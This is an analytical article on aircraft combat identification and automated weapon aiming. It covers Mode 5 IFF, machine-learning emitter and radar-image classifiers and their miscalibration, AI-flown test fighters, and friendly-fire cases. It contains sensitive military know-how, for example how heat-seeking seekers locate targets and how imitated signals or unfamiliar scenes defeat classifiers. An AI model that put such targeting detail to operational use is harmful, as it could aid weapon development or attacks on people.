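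Mode 5, the replacement, has a new signal and stronger encryption. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a test report on the system, describes two features that address missing replies from friendly aircraft. Transponders wait for a random interval before they reply, so answers from aircraft flying close together no longer overlap. The interrogator can also send a last query, called a lethal interrogation, just before a weapon is fired. This query draws a reply even from a transponder in standby. Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020), which relays a manufacturer's account, adds that it works when an aircraft is keeping radio silence.

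The last query, called the lethal interrogation, does not help if the transponder has no power, the wrong key or a blocked antenna. It also depends on the shooter's equipment. In a joint test off the US East Coast in 2013, in which American and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties, many types of interrogator and transponder worked together. But both Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, needed improvements in how they used the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not come online at the start of its scheduled part in the test because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could identify a friend but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, the datalink that allied forces share, so another crew relying on that link might still see the friend as unidentified. DOT&E expected upgrades over the following years,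 so these results do not describe the equipment of 2026.

The changeover also creates a new reason for friendly aircraft to fail to identify themselves. Collins Aerospace, which makes IFF equipment, says the responsible Pentagon office has stopped generating Mode 4 keys, and its parent company, RTX, dates the change to June 2020. An allied aircraft with only Mode 4 cannot get a current American key, so it cannot give American forces a valid encrypted reply even if its transponder works.

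## Target identification by machine learning

When another aircraft or a ground radar does not identify itself as friendly, a crew can examine what it transmits and how it appears to the sensors. Aircraft software has long compared this evidence with stored descriptions. Engineers now also train models on recorded examples. Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that it had tested one such model in flight on an F-35.

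### Stored libraries and trained classifiers

A receiver first measures the radar signal. *RadarML* (2026), a collection of recorded radar pulses for testing such receivers, varies four features: the centre frequency, the range of frequencies a pulse covers, its length, and its modulation (how the frequency or phase changes during the pulse). A stored library lists the values expected from each known radar. The software compares the measurements with every entry and finds one match, several, or none.

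The F-35 relies on a library of this kind, according to Trevithick's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026). The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing analyses unfamiliar signals from around the world and sends aircraft updated files. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that an update takes hours for a growing number of systems and months for older aircraft.

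Developers train a classifier on many labelled examples instead of giving it a list of expected values. They adjust its internal numbers until the correct label usually gets the highest raw score. For an image, the input is the brightness of each pixel. A final calculation, called softmax, turns the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. If type *i* has raw score *z*ᵢ, its percentage is 100 × e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the types.

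Raw scores of 3, 0.5 and 0 for three radar types become about 88, 7 and 4 percent, and the classifier chooses the first type. Raw scores of −5, −7.5 and −8 give the same percentages, because only the differences between the scores matter. A signal that resembles none of the three types can therefore receive 88 percent for one of them.

A classifier can use combinations of small differences that no analyst has written into a library, so it may separate two radars whose library entries overlap. But it is harder for an analyst to read and correct than a library entry, because what a classifier learns in training is spread over many numbers that mean little individually. When a radar is missing from the library, the search often finds no match and the pilot sees an unknown, whereas a basic classifier given a radar missing from its training data still labels it as one of the types it was trained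 on.

### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin (2026) tested its model, under the name Project Overwatch, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The model labelled emitters, meaning radars, communications equipment and other sources of radio transmissions. Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, adds that the F-35's fusion system received confusing inputs during the demonstration.

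A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the new model in the same format. This lets a pilot notice when the two disagree, although it doesn't show which is right.

After the flight, an automated tool labelled the new emitters, and engineers retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. Trevithick notes that the total time is unknown, because engineers also had to get the data off the aircraft and send the update back. Retraining this quickly also risks teaching the model wrong labels. If the tool gives a new radar the wrong name, the model will learn that name and may repeat it with a high score on every later flight. Lockheed's announcement describes no check of the labels before the next flight.

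All of this comes from the maker, Lockheed, which paid for the project itself. Lockheed published neither an error rate nor the number of emitters. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) says the flight probably took place over the nearby Nevada range, which has real air defence systems and equipment that imitates others. If so, the testers knew what most of the emitters were and could have counted the model's mistakes. The announcement supports the claim that a model can run on the F-35's computers and label emitters in flight, but readers cannot judge from it how often those labels are right.

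### New scenes and new angles

Public research on radar images shows the errors more clearly. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of these images showing ten types of military vehicle. Modern neural networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99 percent of the images.

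Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle was similar in the training and test pictures, so the network could learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle.

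Shaya then used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a larger dataset that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. He trained the network on two simple scenes, then tested it on new pictures from those scenes and on three cluttered scenes not used in training. Random guessing would identify the correct type 2.5 percent of the time.

| What the network saw | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
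|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle with a narrow margin of ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 percentage points, but most of the loss remained, so the network's reliance on the background explains only part of the problem. A second network, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

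Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the angles in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help, because it left fewer pictures from the most useful angle.

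An aircraft can easily cross such a gap. From an altitude of 6 kilometres, a vehicle appears 30 degrees below the horizon at a ground distance of 10.4 kilometres and 45 degrees below it at 6 kilometres. A crew that changes its route to avoid a missile site may therefore take the model outside the conditions in which it was accurate. This is a design-limit failure, and the sensor picture may look clear when it happens.

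### Types the model does not know

An enemy may also use equipment that was not in the training data. Researchers try to solve this by designing classifiers that can leave an object unidentified. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which deals with radio signals from drones, defines the goal as identifying the known types correctly and labeling everything else "unknown".

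A simple method is to reject any label whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose a receiver picks up 100 signals from known radars and 20 from new ones. A threshold that keeps 90 of the known signals rejects the other 10 as unknown. If 30 percent of the new signals also pass, the model labels six new signals as known radars. A higher threshold would reject more of those six, but also more signals that the model could have named correctly.

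*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) measures this trade-off by the share of unknown transmitters accepted when the threshold is set to accept 90 percent of known ones. Developers have to choose the threshold before deployment, using signals they already have. A different receiver can shift all the scores, so a threshold that worked in the laboratory may accept far more unknown signals in flight.

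Updating a model for only some target types can make it worse at identifying the others. Shaya gave his network pictures from the test angle for most vehicle types, but only pictures from other angles for a few. With a 45-degree gap between those angles and the test angle, the network identified those few types correctly 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had pictures from the test angle. It misidentified most pictures of those few as one of the types that had test-angle pictures. Radio signals may behave differently, but engineers who retrain a model between sorties have good reason to retest the types they did not update.

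Collecting more examples is the obvious remedy, but it is hard with enemy equipment. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from any angle, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) describes the same problem with aircraft, because unfriendly countries hide what theirs can do. Developers can generate artificial pictures from real ones to fill in missing angles, but these cannot reliably show a feature of the equipment that nobody on their side has seen.

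Opponents can also withhold or imitate signals. Craig Andrle, who commanded an American F-35 wing, described patrols near Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. Intelligence reports placed an SA-20, a Russian-made air defence system, in the area, but an F-35 did not identify it. Andrle thought the system might be using a war reserve mode, a way of operating that its owner hides in peacetime. The jet flagged the object, and ground staff updated the data so NATO aircraft could recognise it later.

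*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) includes imitated signals among the things an unknown-emitter detector should catch. A poor imitation may score low enough for a threshold to reject it, but the classifier gives a good imitation the same high score as the radar it copies.

### When a score of 90 percent is right 25 times in 100

A crew can allow for a classifier's mistakes if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match its accuracy. For example, about 90 in 100 of the labels it scores at 90 percent are correct.

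In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One, the program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

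Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) also carried the story, but it credited Defense One, so it is not independent confirmation. The figures come from Simpson's spoken summary, which doesn't include the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of each. The test is still a useful warning about overconfidence, but 25 percent cannot be taken as the normal accuracy of military image recognition, especially in 2026.

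By his two figures, if a classifier labels 100 objects "hostile" with a score of 90 percent each, only 25 of the labels are right. If the classifier were well calibrated, about 90 would be right, and the count would rarely fall below 80 by chance. Its scores overstate its accuracy by 65 percentage points.

An error of that size can reverse the decision to fire. Suppose that every object wrongly labeled an enemy is a friend, and that shooting down a friend is five times as bad as letting an enemy go. The threshold for firing is then 5/6, or 83 percent, so a score of 90 percent passes. If 90 of the 100 labels were right, firing at all 100 objects would hit 10 friends and do 50 units of harm, while holding fire would let 90 enemies go and do 90 units. With only 25 right, firing would hit 75 friends and do 375 units of harm, compared with 25 units for holding fire.

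Developers can correct the scores by testing the classifier and replacing "90 percent" with the accuracy they observe. This doesn't make the labels more accurate, and the correction holds only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose 90 percent of labels are right in familiar conditions and 25 percent are right in unfamiliar ones. If half the objects come from each, the average is 57.5 percent, which is too low a score for objects in familiar conditions and far too high for the rest. The corrected score also depends on the mix of friends and enemies in the test, so it needs adjusting for the mix the pilot faces.

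### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects in drone video, satellite pictures and other data, mainly for analysts on the ground. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell to 30 percent in snow. These figures are second-hand. York credits them to Bloomberg, although the headline refers to the New York Times, and does not give the number of images or describe the test.

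They also leave out false alarms. If a model labels 60 of 100 tanks correctly but also labels 60 trucks as tanks, it has found 60 percent of the tanks, but only half its labels are right. Kraus (2026) says in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. That figure counts wrong labels, so it isn't an earlier measurement of the same thing as the 60 percent.

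Maven may have done worse in snow because its training data included too little of it. The Wire China's account of the technology's early use in deserts fits that explanation. But snow also hides vehicles, and York gives no figure for soldiers' accuracy in snow, so the comparison cannot show whether the problem was the training data or the difficulty of the images.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

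Maven has spread widely since then, and its oversight has become more formal. In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then produced Maven's image models, created evaluation criteria and a standard document for describing each model. It accredited two models, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American policy institute CSIS, says the system's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. It measures gains only in speed and staffing. In those exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. It gives no recognition accuracy figure newer than the 60 percent. People still check the models' labels, although GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the pace is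 eroding their ability to do so.

Researchers have also built tests that are harder to pass by accident. For *BladeSEI* (2026), White, Jones and colleagues recorded pulses from 12 radio transmitters on four receiver channels in three sessions over two days, and changed the transmitters' temperature for one session. They wanted to learn whether software can recognise an individual transmitter on another day or through another receiver channel. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) trained a model on radar echoes mixed with jamming. The model rejected unknown targets better than competing models, but the paper's measured data covered only three types of target.

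Published accuracy in new scenes is still low. On ATRNet-STAR's official scene-change test, networks that use ordinary radar pictures scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent, according to Shaya. Military developers may have better models and far more data than they publish. The public evidence shows that retraining has become faster, some models are small enough to run on a fighter, and tests are more demanding, but it doesn't establish how accurate any model is aboard a combat aircraft in unfamiliar conditions.

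### Ambiguous signals

Supporters of such models can argue that they help most when signals are ambiguous. A model adds little when the library gives one clear match, but when there are two matches or none, the pilot has to identify the signal while flying, and a model that detects finer differences could save valuable seconds. Andrle's patrol shows the need, since the F-35 could not identify a system that intelligence had already located.

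Critics can reply that a pilot is least able to catch the model's mistakes when the library cannot identify an emitter. Suppose an aircraft detects 100 emitters. The library identifies 80 by itself, and the model agrees every time. Of the other 20, the model names 12 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 92 percent, but it is only 60 percent accurate on the emitters for which the pilot needs it. The pilot sees 12 correct names and 8 wrong ones instead of 20 unknowns, and may have no means of telling which names are wrong.

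Showing both identifications, as Overwatch did, doesn't fully solve this. If the library has no match, the crew has no second identification to compare with the model's label. The two systems may also use the same receivers, so a corrupted measurement could cause errors in both. On Andrle's patrol, the crew would have noticed a wrong label only because they had intelligence reports to check it against.

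The critics' reply is stronger when the label might lead to a shot than when it only helps the pilot avoid danger. A pilot who detours around a radar that the model has mislabeled as an SA-20 loses time and fuel, while a pilot who fires because of a wrong label may kill friendly forces or civilians. The model therefore needs to be much less accurate to warn of possible threats than to justify an attack. To support using it to justify attacks, Lockheed would need to publish the model's error rate on the signals that the existing library could not identify.

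## Automatic aiming, from gunsights to AI pilots

Once a crew has decided to attack a target, the aircraft has to send a weapon to where the target will be when the weapon arrives. Gun shells and unguided bombs cannot correct their course in flight as guided missiles can, so the pilot and the computer have to work out the aim beforehand. Engineers automated that work in stages. Gunsights estimated how far ahead of the target to aim, bombing computers timed the release, and experimental fighters of the early 1980s steered automatically. More recently, researchers have trained software to choose the manoeuvres as well.

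### The lead-computing gunsight

The lead is the target's speed across the line of sight multiplied by the shell's flight time. If the target crosses at 200 metres a second and the shell flies for 0.6 seconds, the lead is 120 metres. A 10 percent error in the flight time shifts the aim by 12 metres. An F-15 is about 19 metres long, so a burst meant for its middle would pass ahead of the nose or behind the tail.

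A lead-computing gunsight therefore needs the range, the target's relative motion and the shell's flight time. Radar usually supplies the range, and the computer works out the flight time from the range and stored data on how the shell slows down. The sight gets the relative motion from the fighter's own turn. While the pilot follows the target, the fighter turns at the same rate as the line of sight, and gyroscopes measure that rate. Multiplying the rate by the flight time gives the lead as an angle.

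If the target in the example is 600 metres away, the line of sight turns at 200/600, or a third of a radian (19 degrees) a second. Over 0.6 seconds, it turns about 11 degrees. The sight moves its aiming mark that far from the line of the gun, so when the pilot flies the mark onto the target, the gun points the right distance ahead of the target.

The simplest version of this calculation treats the target's path as straight. A target turning at 5 g drifts about 9 metres off a straight path in 0.6 seconds and 35 metres in 1.2 seconds, because the error grows with the square of the flight time. A better sight can allow for a steady turn, but no sight can allow for one that begins after the pilot fires. The pilot gets little warning of such errors, since the mark can sit steadily on the target even when the range is wrong. Loskill, a US Air Force major, flight-tested gun attacks on bombers, cruise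 missiles and fighters, measured many limits of the F-15's sight, and studied the case for one that would work from any angle.

The pilot also has to hold the mark on the target. Kopp (1982), in *Integrated Flight and Fire Control*, wrote that a pilot may notice a change in the target's direction half a second late, and in that time a crossing target covers 100 metres. Fighter controls add to the difficulty because they must respond quickly in violent manoeuvres. That sensitivity makes pilots overcorrect when making small adjustments, and the nose may swing back and forth across the target.

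### Computed bomb release

Bombing depends on timing as well as direction. A bomb released from an aircraft flying level at 250 metres a second and a height of 1,000 metres falls for about 14 seconds and travels almost 3.6 kilometres forward, ignoring air resistance. Each tenth of a second of delay in releasing it moves the impact by 25 metres.

With computed release, the pilot places a marker over the target and designates that point. The computer stores the point, uses the navigation system to track the aircraft's movement relative to it, and keeps recalculating where a bomb would land if released now. The pilot follows steering instructions and, in a typical system, holds down the release button to permit the drop. The computer, rather than the pilot, chooses the moment, releasing the bomb when the predicted impact reaches the designated point.

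Kopp traces automatic bomb release to fighters of the 1960s that carried a separate computer for it. Later designs combined that computer with the one used for air-to-air attack. The aircraft usually had to fly with its wings level for automatic release, which made it easier for gunners on the ground to hit.

The computer can correct for the pilot's timing but not for errors in its own data. If it calculates from a height of 1,100 metres when the aircraft is really at 1,000, the bomb in the example lands about 170 metres short. A pilot who has designated the right spot and followed the steering correctly may have no sign of the error until the bomb explodes.

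### Steering the whole aircraft

Computers could already fly the approach in some interceptors. Kopp mentions the F-106, which could make fully automatic intercepts, and the F-14, whose fire-control system could steer it into position to launch a missile. Gunnery needs much finer control, because the whole aircraft has to point to within a fraction of a degree.

The US Air Force tested this in an F-15B, which made its first trial flight on 19 May 1981. According to Retiree News' *Check Six* (2018), its flight controls could accept commands from the pilot and the new system at the same time. A pod under the fuselage carried a television camera and a laser. The pilot locked the camera on the target, the tracker kept the laser pointed at it, and the computer received an accurate direction and distance. On the pilot's command, the computer turned the aircraft towards the target, then matched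 the turn of the nose to the movement of the line of sight to it. In Kopp's general account of such systems, the computer also fires the gun, so the pilot's last firm decision may be to start the attack.

The pod had to be aligned precisely with the aircraft. At 945 metres, the range of the best-known gun test, a misalignment of 0.3 degrees would move the aim by about 5 metres, and the computer would hold it steadily at the wrong point.

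Engineers restricted how hard the computer could manoeuvre. In air-to-air gunnery it could command from +6 to −1 g in pitch, and up to 60 degrees a second in roll and 6 degrees a second in yaw. In ground gunnery the pitch limits were +2 and −2 g. The system could not take control outside set limits of range, altitude and orientation. If its self-checks found a critical failure in flight, it disconnected and left the pilot flying. Kopp relays a claim that preflight ground tests could detect 94 percent of failures.

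In one automatic attack with live ammunition, the F-15 fired 110 rounds in 1.1 seconds at a towed target in a 2.7 g turn and hit it 18 times. Kopp thought 18 hits were enough to put any fighter out of action. But this was a single pass at a target that could not react. He also gives no score for a pilot aiming by hand under the same conditions, so the result does not show how much the coupling helped.

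The Air Force's larger claim was a 24-fold gain in lethality. Kopp explains that this figure multiplies three expected gains. Chances to fire would last four times as long, hits would triple, and the first hit would come in half the time. The product probably counts some of the improvement twice, because a longer chance to fire is one reason for scoring more hits. Kopp called the figure theoretical, and the evaluation meant to measure the real gain had not yet taken place.

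The claim that automatic attacks would make aircraft ten times as likely to survive ground missions was just as untested, although the proposed mechanism was clear. The computer could release bombs accurately while the aircraft was turning, so the aircraft no longer had to fly straight towards the guns. The flight tests also had problems with the pilot's control of the pod and with tracking ground targets.

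*Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI)/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System* describes a later programme that extended automated attack to a modified F-16 with an infrared sensor and a laser rangefinder. Engineers wrote the steering rules for both aircraft. Kopp expected better software to eventually make automatic dogfighting possible.

### AlphaDogfight and perfect information

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested that idea in simulation in 2020. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), eight companies entered agents (programs that fly an aircraft by themselves) in a series of knockout tournaments called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning agent then beat an expert human pilot.

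The second-placed team explained its method in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that score well. The team trained separate programs for different parts of a fight and another to choose among them as the fight developed. Its agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

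The trials pitted one aircraft against another at close range, and the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position and movement, which no radar or camera does. The 12-metre miss in the gunsight example comes from an imperfect measurement, which these agents never had to deal with. They also never had to find their opponent, tell it apart from a wingman or notice that a sensor had lost it. The results are good evidence that an agent can out-manoeuvre a skilled pilot when both fly in a simulator, but they provide little evidence of how well it would aim with real sensors.

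### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

DARPA and the Air Force next moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt for research. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) dates the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI to 2023. According to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI*, a Vietnamese news report, the programme included 21 test flights, and the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of around 1,900 kilometres an hour.

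Test pilots in the X-62A's cockpit monitored the software and could switch it off and take over at any time. But at that combined speed, two aircraft on a collision course close a 600-metre gap in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot who must first notice that a manoeuvre has gone wrong cannot count on correcting it in that time, so safety also depends on how far apart the aircraft stay and on limits built into the software.

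DARPA (2026) says the flights proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight, but it gives no record of wins and losses. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while the software flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of another jet. Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) that the Air Force planned to have more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with AI, with the first operating by 2028. Kendall's flight showed confidence in the test aircraft, but its reliability can't be measured from a single demonstration.

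### Twenty-seven intercepts with an infrared pod

In April 2026, the X-62A tracked a target in flight with its own sensor. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reported on 4 August that AI agents had completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. An infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A tracked a crewed T-38 jet trainer by its heat and passed the data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position.

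Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends that practice on the grounds that engineers try to test one thing at a time, and simulated data lets them study the flying without the noise and gaps of a real sensor. The April flights used live sensors, which makes them a more demanding test than the AlphaDogfight simulations.

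An infrared sensor does not normally measure distance, so the aircraft has to estimate it, for example by moving sideways and measuring the change in the target's direction. If the aircraft moves 1 kilometre, the direction to an object 10 kilometres away shifts by about 6 degrees, and to one 20 kilometres away by about 3. The estimate becomes unreliable if the target turns in the meantime. Neither account explains how the agent judged distance. An aircraft can reach an intercept position despite errors that would make a gun shot miss, so success at interception does not show that the agent could aim a gun.

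The Air Force has announced that the agents completed 27 intercepts, but the accounts do not give the number of attempts or define success. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten, because an agent with that rate would have about a 6 percent chance of completing 27 in a row. Failures could be much more common in combat, because the testers chose the target and knew where it was.

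Nobody fired at the T-38 because people were flying it. The published accounts mention no simulated shots, decoys or jamming, and no bystander aircraft that the agent had to leave alone. Lockheed Martin, which made the agent and the pod, claimed the test showed its AI working reliably "aboard an operational combat aircraft", but the X-62A is a heavily modified research aircraft and the company published no failure rate.

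A parallel set of flights tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operators' limits. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, adds that the test aircraft will receive a radar and more computing capacity. A radar would let the agent measure distance directly, but its transmissions could reveal the aircraft. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports more than 30 proposals for tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, although the organisers had planned to pick only three.

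### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much flying researchers can do. The VENOM programme converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI. DARPA announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had controlled one of them in flight over Florida. Engineers added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

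In this human-on-the-loop arrangement, the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The switch protects against a visible mistake, such as a turn towards the ground. It helps less if the agent flies smoothly towards the wrong aircraft, because the pilot then has to know which aircraft the agent is pursuing.

DARPA's announcement covers flight control and does not describe any weapon tests. Flights with several aircraft and work on combat beyond visual range were still to come. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. The flights did not address whether an uncrewed aircraft may fire without a person's approval.

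### When the aim is precise but the point is wrong

All these systems help a weapon hit its aim point. They do not correct a wrong aim point, so a more accurate weapon only hits the wrong place more reliably. In two American attacks, one with a satellite-guided bomb and one with laser-guided missiles, the weapons worked but an input was wrong.

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The bomb carried a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* gives the bomb's expected accuracy as 13 metres when everything works, and the minimum distance for friendly troops as a quarter of a mile.

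Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reconstructed the error from a senior defence official's account. An American air controller on the ground had used a GPS receiver to calculate a Taliban outpost's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he recalculated it. The receiver's battery then died. After he replaced it, the receiver restarted showing its own position, as its makers had programmed it to do. The controller did not know it would do this and sent those coordinates to the bomber.

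*Defense Department Report, December 5* gave the first American count of the dead as three US soldiers and five Afghan fighters. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* later put the Afghan dead at about 25, based on interviews with local fighters and officials. The chief spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, said he had no reason to challenge that estimate. Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day, was among the wounded. Both newspapers relied on unnamed defence officials for the cause, and Central Command would not comment on it while its investigation continued. The explanation is therefore well reported but did not come from a published inquiry.

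The coordinates were valid, so they would not have looked odd on their own. The controller could have caught the error by comparing them with the position he had sent to the F/A-18 minutes earlier, but the two aircraft used different notations. For example, 31 degrees 30 minutes is 31.5 in decimal degrees, and few people can compare a whole set of such figures at a glance. A computer can do it instantly, and can also warn when a target position matches that of the person requesting the strike.

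The official Loeb cited called the error understandable under stress and wanted better training on the receiver. Training would help those who remember it, but the men at Showali Kowt had just had their first night's sleep in three days. A receiver that restarted with a blank target field would have protected even a controller who didn't know about the problem.

The Apache attack happened on 17 February 1991, shortly before the ground war against Iraq. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, reconstructed it from interviews and the helicopters' recordings. Three Apache helicopters took off at night, in blowing sand, to look for Iraqi vehicles north of the American line. The battalion commander, acting as gunner in the lead helicopter, saw two vehicles and measured their position with a laser. The computer stored the result correctly, but he read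 out the line below it, a search position he had typed in earlier. The screen did not distinguish positions typed by hand from those measured by laser.

| Position | North–south grid line | East–west grid line | Distance from the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, by GPS after the attack | 96.5 | 24.7 | – |
| Laser measurement, stored first | 96.6 | 24.5 | About 0.2 km |
| Typed search position, which the gunner read out | 91.6 | 27.0 | About 5.4 km |

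*Grid lines are 1 kilometre apart. The numbers of the north–south lines rise towards the east, and those of the east–west lines rise towards the north. The distances are calculated from the rounded positions.*

The ground commander checked the position he heard against earlier reports. It matched a place where his troops had fired at a suspected enemy vehicle, so he authorised the attack. His confirmation relied on the number that the gunner had misread, so it was not the separate evidence it sounded like.

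The other crews nearly caught the mistake. When the commander asked for verification, one gunner got a position close to the true one but concluded that his own navigation system was faulty. Another crew's reading also disagreed with the commander's, but the commander told GAO that he had not heard it. He misread the screen again, and after his gun jammed a few rounds in, he fired two Hellfire missiles. They destroyed two American vehicles, killed two soldiers and wounded six.

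GAO found that human error was the primary cause and found no evidence of equipment failure. It thought fatigue, which the Army's investigation had not considered, might have contributed. The finding of human error is fair given how the equipment was built, but it leaves out how easily a different screen could have prevented the mistake. Labeling each position "typed" or "laser" would have given a tired gunner one more chance to notice it.

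Two days earlier, in daylight, another gunner from the same battalion had mistaken an American Bradley armoured vehicle for an enemy one and fired a Hellfire missile at it. He was looking through the main targeting sight but had accidentally selected the helmet sight to direct the missile, so it followed the wrong line and missed. If automation had corrected his aim but not his identification of the target, the missile would have killed the crew.

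On 17 February, the aircraft's heading was the best clue. The lead Apache pointed 70 degrees from north, almost due east, and stopped about 3.4 kilometres from the vehicles. Based on those figures, the position the commander read out was to the north-northwest, about 90 degrees to the left of where he was looking. The computer had the aircraft's heading and both stored positions, so it could have made that comparison before he fired.

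## How heat-seeking missiles track a target and what misleads them

The Hellfire missiles that hit the two American vehicles in 1991 were laser-guided, so they flew to the spot where the helicopter crew aimed a laser. A heat-seeking missile instead has a seeker that measures the direction of a heat source, and it steers by that direction until it reaches the source or loses it. The best-known example, the Sidewinder, entered service in 1956, and manufacturers have produced more than 110,000. By one estimate, heat-seeking missiles caused 90 percent of American aircraft losses in combat between 1984 and 2009.

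A seeker follows a source of heat. Wally Schirra, a Navy pilot who later became an astronaut, visited the laboratory where engineers were developing the Sidewinder and watched a seeker follow his cigarette. A seeker can't distinguish a friendly aircraft's engine from an enemy's by its heat. When the Kuwaiti Hornet shot down the three American F-15Es in March 2026, its missiles worked but had been fired at friendly aircraft.

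### Finding the direction of a heat source

A heat detector on its own gives the same output wherever the source lies in its view. A small telescope in front of it narrows the view and gives a more precise direction, but the target can then leave the view more easily. Early seekers had a fairly wide view and used a spinning disc to locate the source within it.

A German seeker of the Second World War, code-named Hamburg, used the simplest kind of disc, half clear and half black. It worked in four steps:

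1. The telescope forms a small image of the heat source on the disc, away from the centre if the source is off to one side.
2. The detector behind the disc receives heat only while the clear half covers the image, so its signal switches on and off once per turn.
3. A circuit compares the timing of the signal with the position of the disc. A source to the right switches the signal on a quarter of a turn later than a source above.
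4. The missile turns in the direction that matches the timing.

This method gives the direction of the error but not its size, which is enough to track a slow ship but not an aircraft. Later discs carried a pattern of narrow spokes that showed both the direction and the rough size of the error. The spokes also chopped the heat of a small source, such as an engine, into rapid pulses, while a sunlit cloud covered several spokes at once and gave an almost steady signal that the circuit could filter out. But the spokes narrowed towards the centre of the disc, where even an engine's image covered several of them, so the signal from an aircraft straight ahead almost disappeared.

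In the next generation, the disc stood still and a tilted, spinning mirror swept the image around it in a circle. A centred target produced a clear signal, so the missile could make small corrections instead of swinging its fins from one extreme to the other. Later seekers scanned the scene in a more complex pattern and stored the results to build a rough picture. The AIM-9X, the latest Sidewinder, has a grid of detectors that records a heat image directly, much as a digital camera records light. Software can then use the shape and size of each source as well as its direction.

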